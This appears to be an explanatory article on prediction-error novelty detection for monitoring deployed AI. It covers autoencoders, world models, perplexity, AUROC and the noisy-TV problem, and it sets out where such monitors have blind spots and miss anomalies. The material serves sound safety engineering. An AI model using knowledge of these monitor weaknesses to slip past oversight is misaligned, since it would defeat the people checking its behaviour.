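# Prediction-error novelty detection for monitoring deployed AI, and its false alarms on random inputs

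## What a novelty detector measures

A novelty detector is a program that scores how much an input differs from a set of reference data and flags the input if its score passes a threshold. The reference data are ordinary examples, often the same ones used to train the system being monitored. The detector runs alongside a machine-learning system after deployment, when nobody selects the system's inputs or is available to check its answers. Much of the literature uses the term out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead, where an OOD input is one that comes from a different distribution than the reference data, and an in-distribution input is one that comes from the same distribution.

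On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a driverless Waymo car hit a backwards-facing pickup that was being towed improperly, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car carried riders, and nobody was injured. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a prediction error, in which the software misjudged where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions.

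A monitor that looks only for unsafe situations depends on someone's description of what is unsafe, such as a pedestrian in the path or a closing gap. Developers can write rules and collect labelled examples for the hazards they have thought of, but few would think of a pickup travelling at an angle to its own wheels. A novelty detector checks whether an input resembles anything in the reference data. This requires no list of hazards, only a record of ordinary driving, which a fleet has in abundance. But resembling past data does not make an input safe, so engineers with enough resources check for both novelty and known hazards. It is unknown whether a novelty detector would have flagged the Phoenix pickup early enough to matter.

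### From reference data to response

In nearly all designs, engineers gather reference data, fit a score function to them, set a threshold on the score, and decide beforehand what will happen when an input passes the threshold and raises an alarm. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple example for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their reference data are the network's training images. For each image they compute brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and they fit a probability distribution to each of the four properties. The threshold cuts off the extreme values, for instance the outer 1%. If any property of a new image falls outside its range, the system rejects the image before the network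 processes it.

More elaborate detectors mostly change the score. Prediction-error scores use a model that forecasts or reconstructs the input, and a large gap between the model's output and the actual observation indicates novelty. Density scores use a model of how probable each input is under the reference distribution, and a low probability density indicates novelty. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) use this second approach in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, where they define anomalies as the points *x* with *p*(*x*) ≤ τ, where *p* is the density of normal data and τ is the threshold.

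Either kind of score can be computed on the raw input or on the monitored network's internal response to it. Using the internal response makes an alarm ambiguous because, as Dario and colleagues point out, an odd response may come from an odd input or from a network that has misread an ordinary one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further, arguing that testing for atypical features is different from testing whether an input comes from another distribution, and that a detector makes unavoidable errors where the two tests disagree.

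Novelty detection is older than deep learning. Ruff and colleagues trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century. Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), an early landmark for neural networks, estimated the density of the training inputs and linked low density to unreliable outputs. Moya and Hush wrote in 1996 about one-class classification, which means learning the boundary of a single class, here the ordinary one, without a representative sample of anything else. Some authors distinguish between "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty", but Ruff and colleagues observe that the methods for finding them are essentially the same.

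The response to an alert deserves as much thought as the novelty score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) want developers to plan at deployment what the system does immediately, how staff assess the alert, and how they repair the cause. Even a reasonable response can cause problems when there are too many alarms, whatever triggers them. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check first. This precaution had worked in smaller outages. During a power cut in San Francisco one Saturday in December 2025, however, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a backlog of requests caused delays that added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

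### False alarms, recall and AUROC

Suppose a tester has five ordinary inputs, with scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and two anomalous ones, with scores 5 and 9. The detector flags any input that scores above a threshold of 6. It flags one of the five ordinary inputs, so its *false positive rate* is 20%, and one of the two anomalous inputs, so its *recall* is 50%. If the tester lowers the threshold to 4.5, recall rises to 100% and the false positive rate stays at 20%. At a threshold of 8, the false positive rate is 0% and recall is 50%.

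The third common measure, *AUROC*, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The example has ten pairs of one anomalous and one ordinary input. The anomalous input with score 9 scored higher than all five ordinary inputs, and the one with score 5 scored higher than four of them, so the AUROC is 9/10, or 0.9. Assigning scores at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

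An AUROC of 0.9 may be less useful in practice than it sounds, because anomalies are rare. If ten of 10,000 daily inputs are anomalous, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 1% will raise about 100 false alarms and nine true ones each day. Reviewers would then have to check about twelve alarms for each anomaly they find.

The false positive rate is easier to trust than recall, since ordinary inputs are plentiful and a tester can measure it directly. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that nobody has a representative sample of inputs outside a system's intended scope, so testers can compare detectors on chosen datasets but cannot obtain an absolute detection rate. A published recall figure therefore covers only the kinds of anomalies that the testers thought to include.

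### New, wrong and dangerous

People take an alarm to mean at least three different things: that the input is new, that the monitored model is probably wrong about it, or that something harmful is about to happen. In practice, one of these can be true without the others.

A novelty detector can reject images that the network still handles correctly. Dario and colleagues trained a network to locate runways in clear synthetic scenes, then added artificial fog. At the heaviest of three fog levels, the detector rejected about 95% of the images, but the network had located the runway correctly in roughly 70% of the rejected images. With random pixel noise, the detector rejected almost every image even at the lightest level, although the network was still right on about two-thirds of the images.

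A model can also be wrong about familiar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses an image classifier that mislabels 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. The researchers call any input that the model gets wrong *out-of-model-scope*, and they tested how well novelty predicts these errors. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the labels that marked which images came from the foreign dataset, then counted how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught across 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. Median recall of the mistakes stayed below 93% even when the foreign images showed classes that the classifier could not name, which made every answer about them wrong. Recall was lower for blurred or brightened images and for adversarial attacks, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool the model. The exact figures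 depend on the classifier's accuracy and the proportion of foreign images in the test. A better detector would not close the gap, because the missed mistakes are on ordinary images.

Danger is separate from both novelty and error. *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, May 2026) reported a recall of 3,791 robotaxis that, on faster roads, could detect standing water and slow down but then fail to stop. The fault was in how the cars responded after detecting the water. The separation is clearer with a language model. If someone asks it in everyday words how to get into a neighbour's house unnoticed, and it answers accurately, the input is familiar and the answer is correct, but the result may be a burglary. Developers who worry about this use a *guard model*, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe.

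The three kinds of monitor catch different failures, so combining them catches more errors, but it also rejects more correct outputs. On ordinary test images, the runway network erred in 20% of cases. Dario and colleagues tried a check on the aircraft's position and attitude, the novelty detector, and a monitor of the network's internal features. Each alone caught errors amounting to 4 or 5% of all images. Together they caught 9.7%, nearly half the errors, but they also rejected another 31% of all images, on which the network had been right. Dario and colleagues judge this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

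### A coin and something like a coin

Randomness raises false alarms because two kinds of uncertainty can look identical from outside. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness that more data cannot remove, such as a coin flip or sensor noise. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so learning more can remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but could look up the word in a dictionary, which wouldn't help predict the coin flip.

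The difference has a simple arithmetic. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let *p* be the probability of heads. For a coin known to be fair, *p* is 1/2 and the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/4, all of it aleatoric. Now a stranger hands over a metal disc, domed on one face and thicker at one edge. If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seems equally likely, the best forecast is still 1/2 and the variance is still 1/4, but it splits into two parts:

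Var(outcome) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*) = 1/6 + 1/12

The first term is the average randomness of the throw. The second is ignorance about the disc, which shrinks as more throws are observed. After a thousand throws with 700 heads, the second term is about 0.0002, while the first has settled near 0.21. A novelty detector should respond to the second term. The squared error of the first forecast has the same expected value, 1/4, for the coin and the disc, so that error alone does not distinguish them.

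The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so what counts as irreducible depends on what the model can observe. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a noiseless case in which the answer depends on one hidden binary fact. No amount of deployment data gives any information about that fact, but a single observation of a different kind reveals it. For monitoring, then, "more data can remove it" has to mean more data of the right kind.

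### Four sources of prediction error

The most useful list of what goes into a prediction error comes from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, wanted to reward a game-playing program for reaching unfamiliar states, and they used prediction error to recognise such states. They name four causes of a high error. A model that forecasts the next frame from a car's camera can illustrate each:

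1. **Too little data.** The model saw few similar examples in training. The slanted pickup in Phoenix would be one.
2. **Randomness.** The next frame has no single right answer, as with the spray behind a lorry on a wet road.
3. **A model too limited, or missing information.** One still frame does not reveal how fast the car ahead is going, and a small network may be unable to represent the scene however many examples it receives.
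4. **Failed optimisation.** A better forecaster exists among those that the network could have become, but training did not find it.

Prediction error can be high because an input is unlike the training data, which is novelty, or because the outcome being predicted is random. The second case causes the noisy-TV problem, in which irreducible randomness raises the detector's score even when the input is familiar. To avoid this, Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation around a prediction task whose answer contains no randomness.

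Subtracting the aleatoric part and keeping the epistemic part would help a detector, but it would not isolate novelty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count as epistemic both the gap between a trained model and the best model of its type, and the gap between that best model and the best possible predictor. The second gap can be large even where reference data are plentiful. For example, a network too small to capture a busy junction will keep making errors there after training on a million examples of busy junctions.

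High prediction error on ordinary inputs does little harm if it is equally high on all of them, because engineers can set the threshold above it. Error that varies among ordinary inputs is a bigger problem. Suppose the reference data include dry and wet roads, and spray makes the forecaster's error large on the wet ones. A threshold high enough to avoid alarms in the rain may also miss a slanted pickup on a dry afternoon, and lowering it enough to catch the pickup will cause an alarm whenever it rains.

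## Detectors that reconstruct or forecast their input

Prediction-error detectors differ mainly in what they predict. An autoencoder reproduces its current input, a forward model forecasts what a robot or vehicle will observe next, and a language model forecasts the next piece of text.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input *x*, such as an image of 784 pixels, into a much shorter list of numbers called the latent code, which might have 20 entries. The decoder reconstructs the image from that code. Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction *x̂* as close as possible to *x* on the reference data. The networks then stay fixed, and the score of a new input is its squared reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the sum of the squared differences over all pixels.

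Twenty numbers cannot describe every possible arrangement of 784 pixels, so the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in its reference data. It should reconstruct an image poorly if the image lacks those regularities. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck introduced this idea in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (1995) with a system called Hippo. They trained Hippo to reconstruct members of one class and expected it to reconstruct everything else badly.

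### Forward models

A forward model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action that the system is about to perform. The detector then scores the difference between the predicted and actual observations. Including the action helps because a robot causes many of the changes it observes, so a sudden tilt that would otherwise be suspicious is ordinary after a command to turn. However, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, found that including the action raised their detector's AUROC by only 0.01 across six simulated environments.

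Some controllers come with a forward model. The reinforcement-learning algorithm DreamerV3 trains a controller together with a *world model*, a forward model that works on compressed observations. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept it running in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. At every time step, it forecast the next 16 observations. Once those steps had passed, the researchers computed the score as the average absolute difference between forecast and measurement. In a simulated walking task, the smoothed score stayed at or below about 2 until they increased gravity by 50%. The simulated walker then kept falling over, and the score rose with each fall. In a test with a real quadcopter, the score showed a clear peak when someone hit the quadcopter with a broomstick.

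### Language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or word fragment, given the tokens before it. For a text of *T* tokens, the novelty score is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually occurred:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

*Perplexity* is the exponential of *L*. If a four-token text has token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises whenever *L* does, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

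The same formula works for any sequence. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Stochastic Layers for Acoustic Novelty Detection* (2019), Nguyen, Kirsebom and colleagues fitted a sequence model to recordings from a family home and scored each hundredth of a second of new sound. They flagged moments whose log-probability was more than three standard deviations below the mean for held-out recordings. The test recordings contained added alarms, falls, breakages and screams. The detector flagged 91.8% of the anomalous moments, and 95.4% of the moments it flagged were anomalous, although the researchers describe the added sounds as quite easy to detect.

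### Low error far from the reference data

All of these scores assume that error is low on the reference data and high elsewhere. Ordinary training directly lowers error on the reference data but does nothing to raise it elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states that a score is reliable only if error rises as inputs become less probable under the training distribution. Domberg and Schildbach expect compression alone to come close to this, since a latent code just large enough for the training data should have no room for anything else.

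Compression can fail to provide it. Suppose, for example, that the reference data are the points (−2, 0.1), (−1, −0.1), (1, −0.1) and (2, 0.1). They vary far more horizontally than vertically, so their first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, is the horizontal axis. An autoencoder that keeps only this component stores each point's first coordinate and rebuilds the second as zero.

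| Input | Reconstruction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1), a reference point | (2, 0) | 0.01 |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| (1000, 0) | (1000, 0) | 0 |

The detector flags (1, 0.5), which is close to the data but off the axis. It gives the distant point (1000, 0) a lower score than every reference point, so any threshold that flags (1000, 0) also flags all four reference points.

Bouman and Heskes prove the general case in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025), following an analysis from 1988. Let the columns of a matrix *V* be the *d* directions that the model keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Encoding and decoding a centred input *x*, written as a row, gives *x̂* = *xVV*ᵀ. For any point *a* = *cV*ᵀ, where *c* is a row of *d* numbers, *aVV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ = *a* because *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix, so the error is exactly zero. Nothing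 limits the size of *c*, so *a* can be arbitrarily far from the data. A linear autoencoder that has reached its best possible training error keeps the same directions, so it also reconstructs these points with zero error.

Most autoencoders are nonlinear, but they can still have low reconstruction error far outside their training data. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Far enough out in a given direction, no more units switch on or off, and the network acts as a linear map. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and found a region well outside the data where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, avoided this extrapolation, but when the data formed two clusters, the sigmoid network had a band of low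 error between them, where there were no data.

The researchers then trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They decoded points across that space and found an image that shared features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction loss was 0.014, while the lowest loss on any training image was 8.47. The image proves that blind spots exist, but it doesn't show how often a real anomaly falls into one, because the researchers constructed it by searching for low error. The blind spots also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some disappeared after one round of training and reappeared after the next. Bouman and Heskes therefore advise developers to search a trained autoencoder for such points before relying on it.

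Real anomalies can fall into blind spots too. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the ordinary digits and the other seven as anomalies. The original design reached an AUROC of 0.866, so anomalous digits usually scored higher than ordinary ones. But images of a 1 had small errors, even though the autoencoder had never trained on a 1. The researchers suggest that a 1 lies close to the space spanned by the ordinary digits, much as (1000, 0) lies on the axis that the linear model keeps.

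Their tests on photographs went worse for the standard methods. They trained on clean, high-quality images and tested whether reconstruction error could identify damaged ones. A variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution, tends to preserve broad shapes and lose fine detail. Blurred photographs have little fine detail to lose, so it rebuilt strongly blurred images with roughly a ninth of the squared error it made on clean ones. Its average AUROC across seven blur settings was 0.133, so flagging the lowest scores would have worked much better. An ordinary autoencoder copied clean and blurred images almost equally well. Its average AUROC over 16 kinds of damage, including noise, rain and underwater distortion, was 0.504, about the same as guessing.

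Yamaç and colleagues propose penalising an autoencoder during training when it copies artificially damaged inputs too faithfully. This raised the average AUROC on photographs to 0.929, and it helped with rain and underwater images even though the artificial damage included neither. These results come from the researchers' tests of their own method. The method also lacks part of the appeal of novelty detection, because somebody must choose what kinds of damage to simulate.

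Forward models can also miss anomalies when a system is somewhere unfamiliar but each step remains predictable. A delivery robot that has strayed into an empty car park, for example, may move so smoothly that every next observation is easy to forecast. Mittag and colleagues recognised this gap and tried adding a score for unusual combinations of state and action, but it brought no discernible benefit. Their test anomalies were faults such as corrupted observations and failed actions, which tend to make individual steps harder to predict, so the experiment may be weak evidence about whether the score would help in cases like the robot's.

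Averaging can hide an anomaly that causes a large error in only part of the prediction. Domberg and Schildbach found that some changes to a robot did not raise the overall error above its usual noise, although individual measurements, such as the speed of one joint, often deviated clearly. Perplexity has the same weakness. In a 200-token text with a perplexity of 20, replacing one average token with a token of one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity only to about 21. Scoring each joint or token separately avoids this problem but gives the detector many more chances to raise a false alarm.

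### Uneven error among ordinary inputs

Errors can differ widely among ordinary inputs even when the overall error on the reference data is low. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, trained an autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and compared its errors. An error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8. Errors also varied among images of the same digit, so sorting the images by digit would not have fully corrected for the differences.

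Goodge and colleagues describe a factory whose sensors record varied, hard-to-reconstruct activity on weekdays and none at weekends. A little activity on a Sunday should raise an alarm, but it may barely affect the reconstruction error. Ruff and colleagues call this sort of case a contextual anomaly, since the same reading would be normal on a different day. They also warn that ordinary variation, such as differences between healthy people in medical data, can be as large as the difference between ordinary and anomalous cases.

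The squared-error score has no way to take the day into account. Goodge and colleagues show this by writing it as a probability. If the reconstruction errors of ordinary inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1 in every dimension, then

−log *p*(*x* − *x̂*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²/2 + constant

Ranking inputs by squared error is therefore the same as ranking them by improbability if every ordinary input is equally hard to reconstruct. But weekday and weekend inputs are not equally hard to reconstruct.

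ARES, short for Adaptive Reconstruction Error-based Scoring, compares each input with similar reference examples. After training, the detector stores the latent code and reconstruction error of every reference example. For a new input *x*, it finds the ten examples with the nearest codes and subtracts their median error:

*r*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² − median error of the neighbours

An error of 0.1 gives a local score of 0.08 if the neighbours' median is 0.02, but only 0.04 if it is 0.06. ARES then adds half of a density score, which measures how isolated the code of *x* is compared with the codes around it. The density score is meant to catch cases like the factory's Sunday activity, where the error is not unusually high even compared with the neighbours' errors.

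In one set of tests, Goodge and colleagues treated each MNIST digit in turn as anomalous and the other nine as ordinary. ARES had an average AUROC of 0.93, and the best of nine other detectors had 0.86. The advantage almost disappeared on pictures of clothing (0.725 against 0.721) and on a set of retail products (0.635 against 0.634). When the ordinary data contained several classes, the density part alone generally did better than the local reconstruction score, so correcting the error cannot explain all of the MNIST gain.

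ARES is also sensitive to contaminated reference data, because an anomaly among the neighbours makes a new anomaly look ordinary. When anomalies made up 0.5% of the training images in the nine-digit test, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. With 500 neighbours instead of ten, it fell only to 0.81. An operator who collects reference data from a live system would need to inspect the data with unusual care to keep contamination below 0.5%.

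Error varies over time as well as between kinds of input. In one of Domberg and Schildbach's simulations, a robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. The smoothed score peaked at about 1.5 during the normal pick-up and settled near 0.4 while the arm held still. The researchers then simulated an actuator fault by tripling a gear ratio in the elbow, and the score rose to about 1.0. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch this fault would also have raised a false alarm during the pick-up.

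This drift can make a detector look better than it is. If testers introduce a fault partway through a run and compare scores before and after it, they may attribute to the fault a rise that would have happened anyway. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each score with that of a fault-free run at the same time step. In their earlier tests on a simulated lunar lander, this change reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. In the newer study, eight of fifteen detectors separated the later part of a run from the earlier part even without a fault.

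Later detectors adjust for uneven error much as ARES does, though they may not be based on it. Mittag and colleagues take the score at each time step, subtract its ordinary average for that step, divide by its ordinary standard deviation, and average the results over the last 20 steps. The division corrects for differences in the spread of errors. Goodge and colleagues had observed that errors are more spread out where the neighbours' errors are high, but ARES subtracts a median, which leaves the spread unchanged. In the tests by Mittag and colleagues, the adjustment for each time step added 0.009 to the AUROC and the averaging added 0.040. Adjusting by time step suits tasks that begin the same way and proceed at the same pace, unlike a day of city driving. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) has a robot's world model predict a standard deviation with each forecast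 and divides the error by it, so it does not need tasks to share the same timing.

Making the autoencoder more accurate can even out its errors, but the best level of accuracy depends on the data. Yamaç and colleagues point out that a network with too little capacity keeps the features all ordinary inputs share but loses those particular to some of them, which raises the error on ordinary inputs. In their digit experiment, enlarging the latent code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. In their photograph experiment, however, the autoencoder that copied nearly everything could hardly detect anything.

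Between those extremes, an autoencoder usually leaves out part of every input. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) applies ten autoencoders to measurements of starlight and flags the stars that several of them reconstruct badly. The largest error, counting the flagged stars, is about 100 times the smallest. The reconstructions keep each spectrum's overall shape and absorption lines but are smoother than the originals. The noise that the autoencoder smooths away remains in the difference *x* − *x̂*, so a noisy measurement of an ordinary star can receive a higher score than a clean one.

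## The noisy-TV problem: why random inputs look new

A noisy measurement of an ordinary star can get a higher novelty score than a clean one because squared error includes both the model's mistakes and the randomness in the data it predicts. Better training reduces the mistakes but not the randomness, so even a perfect model gives high scores to noisy inputs.

### The error of a perfect model

Suppose a detector uses an input *x* to predict a number *y*, such as the next reading from a sensor. Part of the reading depends on the input, and the rest is noise:

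*y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*

The function *f*(*x*) gives the average reading for that input. The noise *ε* has mean zero and variance σ²(*x*), which can differ between inputs. If the model predicts *f̂*(*x*), its squared error is

(*y* − *f̂*(*x*))² = (*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*))² + 2*ε*(*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*)) + *ε*²

The middle term averages to zero, because the noise in a new reading has mean zero whatever mistake the model makes. The last term averages to σ²(*x*). The expected score is therefore

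E[(*y* − *f̂*(*x*))²] = σ²(*x*) + (*f*(*x*) − *f̂*(*x*))²

A perfect model makes the second term zero and still scores σ²(*x*). If noise differs enough between inputs, it can outweigh a real mistake on something new:

| Input | Noise variance | Squared model error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but noisy | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Novel but quiet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

With Gaussian noise and a threshold of 0.26, the detector would flag about 61% of the noisy ordinary readings and only 46% of the novel ones. If all ordinary readings were noisy, its AUROC would be about 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

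More data would not remove all of the model error, as with the network too small for a busy junction. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) calls the part that would remain "bias" and the part that shrinks with more data "variance". Variance measures how much predictions differ between models of the same type trained on different samples of data. A program looking for something new to learn should seek inputs where the variance is large, but it observes only the total error.

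### Random text has a minimum cost

Log-probability scores have the same problem. Let *p* be the true probabilities of the next character and *q* the model's probabilities. The expected cost of a character, in bits, is

E[−log₂ *q*] = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

The entropy *H*(*p*) measures how random the next character is. The divergence *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) measures how wrong the model is, and it is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. So no model, however well trained, can have an average loss below the entropy.

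An access key might be generated by picking each character at random, with equal probability, from the 26 lower-case letters, the 26 capitals and the ten digits. Even a model that knows exactly how the key was made can only assign each possible character a probability of 1/62. Its prediction error is therefore log₂ 62 ≈ 5.95 bits per character, or about 119 bits for a 20-character key.

Suppose the model reads text in an unfamiliar notation whose rules fully determine the next character, and it gives each correct character a probability of 1/8. Its prediction error is 3 bits per character, all of it because the model hasn't learned the rules. A threshold between 3 and 5.95 bits per character would flag the key, even though the model has nothing left to learn about it, but not the unfamiliar notation.

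### Curiosity, boredom and a television

Researchers first encountered this problem while trying to make programs curious. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding a controller, the part of a program that chooses actions, whenever its world model predicted wrongly. The controller would then seek out situations that the model predicted badly. As the model learned to predict a situation, the reward would shrink, and the controller would become "bored" and move on.

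Later that year, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber pointed out that the model keeps making errors where the environment is random, so the controller keeps getting rewards for returning to these "inherently unpredictable" parts. He suggested rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead, an idea that later researchers developed under the name "learning progress".

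Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) later described a program in front of a screen full of white noise, which is impossible to predict or compress, yet also uninteresting. The paper also describes the opposite case, a program that always stays in the dark, where everything is easy to predict and equally uninteresting. By 2018 researchers were calling the failure the noisy-TV problem, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compared an agent caught in it to a gambler at a slot machine.

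The television was only a thought experiment until Burda, Edwards and colleagues put one in a simulated nine-room maze for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). An agent, a program that learns to act, started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal. When the researchers added a curiosity reward based on prediction error, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

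They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Their agents predicted features of the next image instead of its pixels. Some used features from a fixed random network, and others used features from a network trained to work out which action the agent had taken. The second kind should leave out anything the agent cannot influence, but it does little to filter out the television, because the agent controls it.

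The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, but given enough time, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. The result supports the claim that noise wastes a lot of a curious agent's time, which is weaker than the irresistible attraction the thought experiment predicted. The agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, which may have helped some of them escape. The evidence is limited because the paper's curves generally average only three runs.

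Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen the problem in their tests on video games. Two months later, the paper that introduced random network distillation reported it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores connected rooms. The researchers trained an agent with a prediction-error reward and made the game less predictable with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action in place of the new one. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room or leave it where it was, so its prediction error stayed high. Its average final score was 400, while an agent without any exploration reward scored 2,497. Similar behaviour appeared in two other games, *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

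### The noisy-MNIST test

An agent's behaviour is an indirect measure of its novelty score, because behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and the task. Mavor-Parker and colleagues used a simpler test without an agent, adapted from earlier work by Pathak and colleagues. A predictor sees an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST and has to predict a second image. The first image is always a 0 or a 1. If it is a 0, the second image is identical, and if it is a 1, the second is a random example of a digit from 2 to 9.

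Once the predictor has trained on enough pairs, neither kind is new, so a good novelty score should be equally low for both. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on squared error learned to copy the 0s but could not reduce its error on pairs that began with a 1. Those pairs kept getting much higher scores, including on test images the network had not trained on.

The network cannot do better because it has to predict one image when many could follow. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those possible images, a grey blur that resembles none of them. A pixel that is white (1) in half of the images and black (0) in the other half is like the fair coin. The best prediction is 1/2, and the squared error is 1/4 whichever colour appears. The image's total error is the sum of the errors from many such pixels.

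The test also shows how noise can hide an anomaly. If a 0 were followed by the same 0 with a few pixels missing, the pair would clearly be novel, because it would break a rule that held for every reference pair. But its error would come only from those few pixels, so it would probably score far below an ordinary pair that begins with a 1.

### From a curious agent to a frozen monitor

Unlike an agent trained with a curiosity reward, a monitored system is usually not rewarded for high novelty scores, so it has no reason to seek out noise. Noise still causes false alarms, and the detector misses anomalies when engineers raise its threshold to avoid those alarms.

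The detector's model also usually stays fixed after training. A curious agent keeps updating its model, so errors caused by unfamiliarity fade as it explores and only those caused by noise remain. A fixed model's error stays high on novel inputs, which should make them easier to detect, but it is also high on noisy inputs from the start. How much trouble this causes depends on whether the reference data contain the noise and, if so, whether it appears everywhere or only in some situations.

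Noise that is equally strong throughout the reference data causes few unexpected alarms. Suppose every ordinary reading has Gaussian noise with variance 1 and the model predicts the average correctly. A threshold of 6.63 on the squared error then flags 1% of ordinary readings. Those alarms are false, but the engineers chose their rate in advance.

Noise that is equally large on every input lowers recall. If the model's prediction is off by 0.5 on a novel input with the same noise, the detector catches the error only about 2% of the time. If the noise variance were 0.01 everywhere, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate would be about 0.066, and the detector would catch the same error about 99% of the time.

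Summing the squared errors from many measurements can recover some of the lost recall. If 784 independent measurements each had a noise variance of 1 and the model were off by 0.5 on every one, the sum would pass its own 1% threshold about 98% of the time. Independent noise partly averages out in the sum, while the model's errors add up. Summing does not help when an anomaly affects only one or two measurements.

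Noise that occurs only in some contexts, such as the spray on wet roads, is more troublesome. If the reference data contain plenty of rainy roads, an alarm triggered by the spray is false however large the error. Other examples are the pairs of digits that begin with a 1 and the noisy readings in the earlier table. If engineers raise a single threshold until the overall false positive rate is acceptable, most of the remaining false alarms will come from rainy roads. A detector can instead learn how much noise to expect in each context and adjust its score to match, if it can recognise the context.

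An alarm is arguably correct when the noise source is absent from the reference data. Suppose a delivery robot's camera develops a fault that fills the image with static. The static is random, but it is also new, and the operator would want to know about it. A detector that ignored all random inputs would miss the fault.

Now suppose the camera works, and the robot raises an alarm because the shopping centre has installed a large screen of flickering advertisements. The screen is new too, so the alarm is correct for an operator who wants to hear about anything unfamiliar. An operator who wants alarms only when the robot may make a mistake could reasonably call this alarm false if the robot drives past the screen without difficulty.

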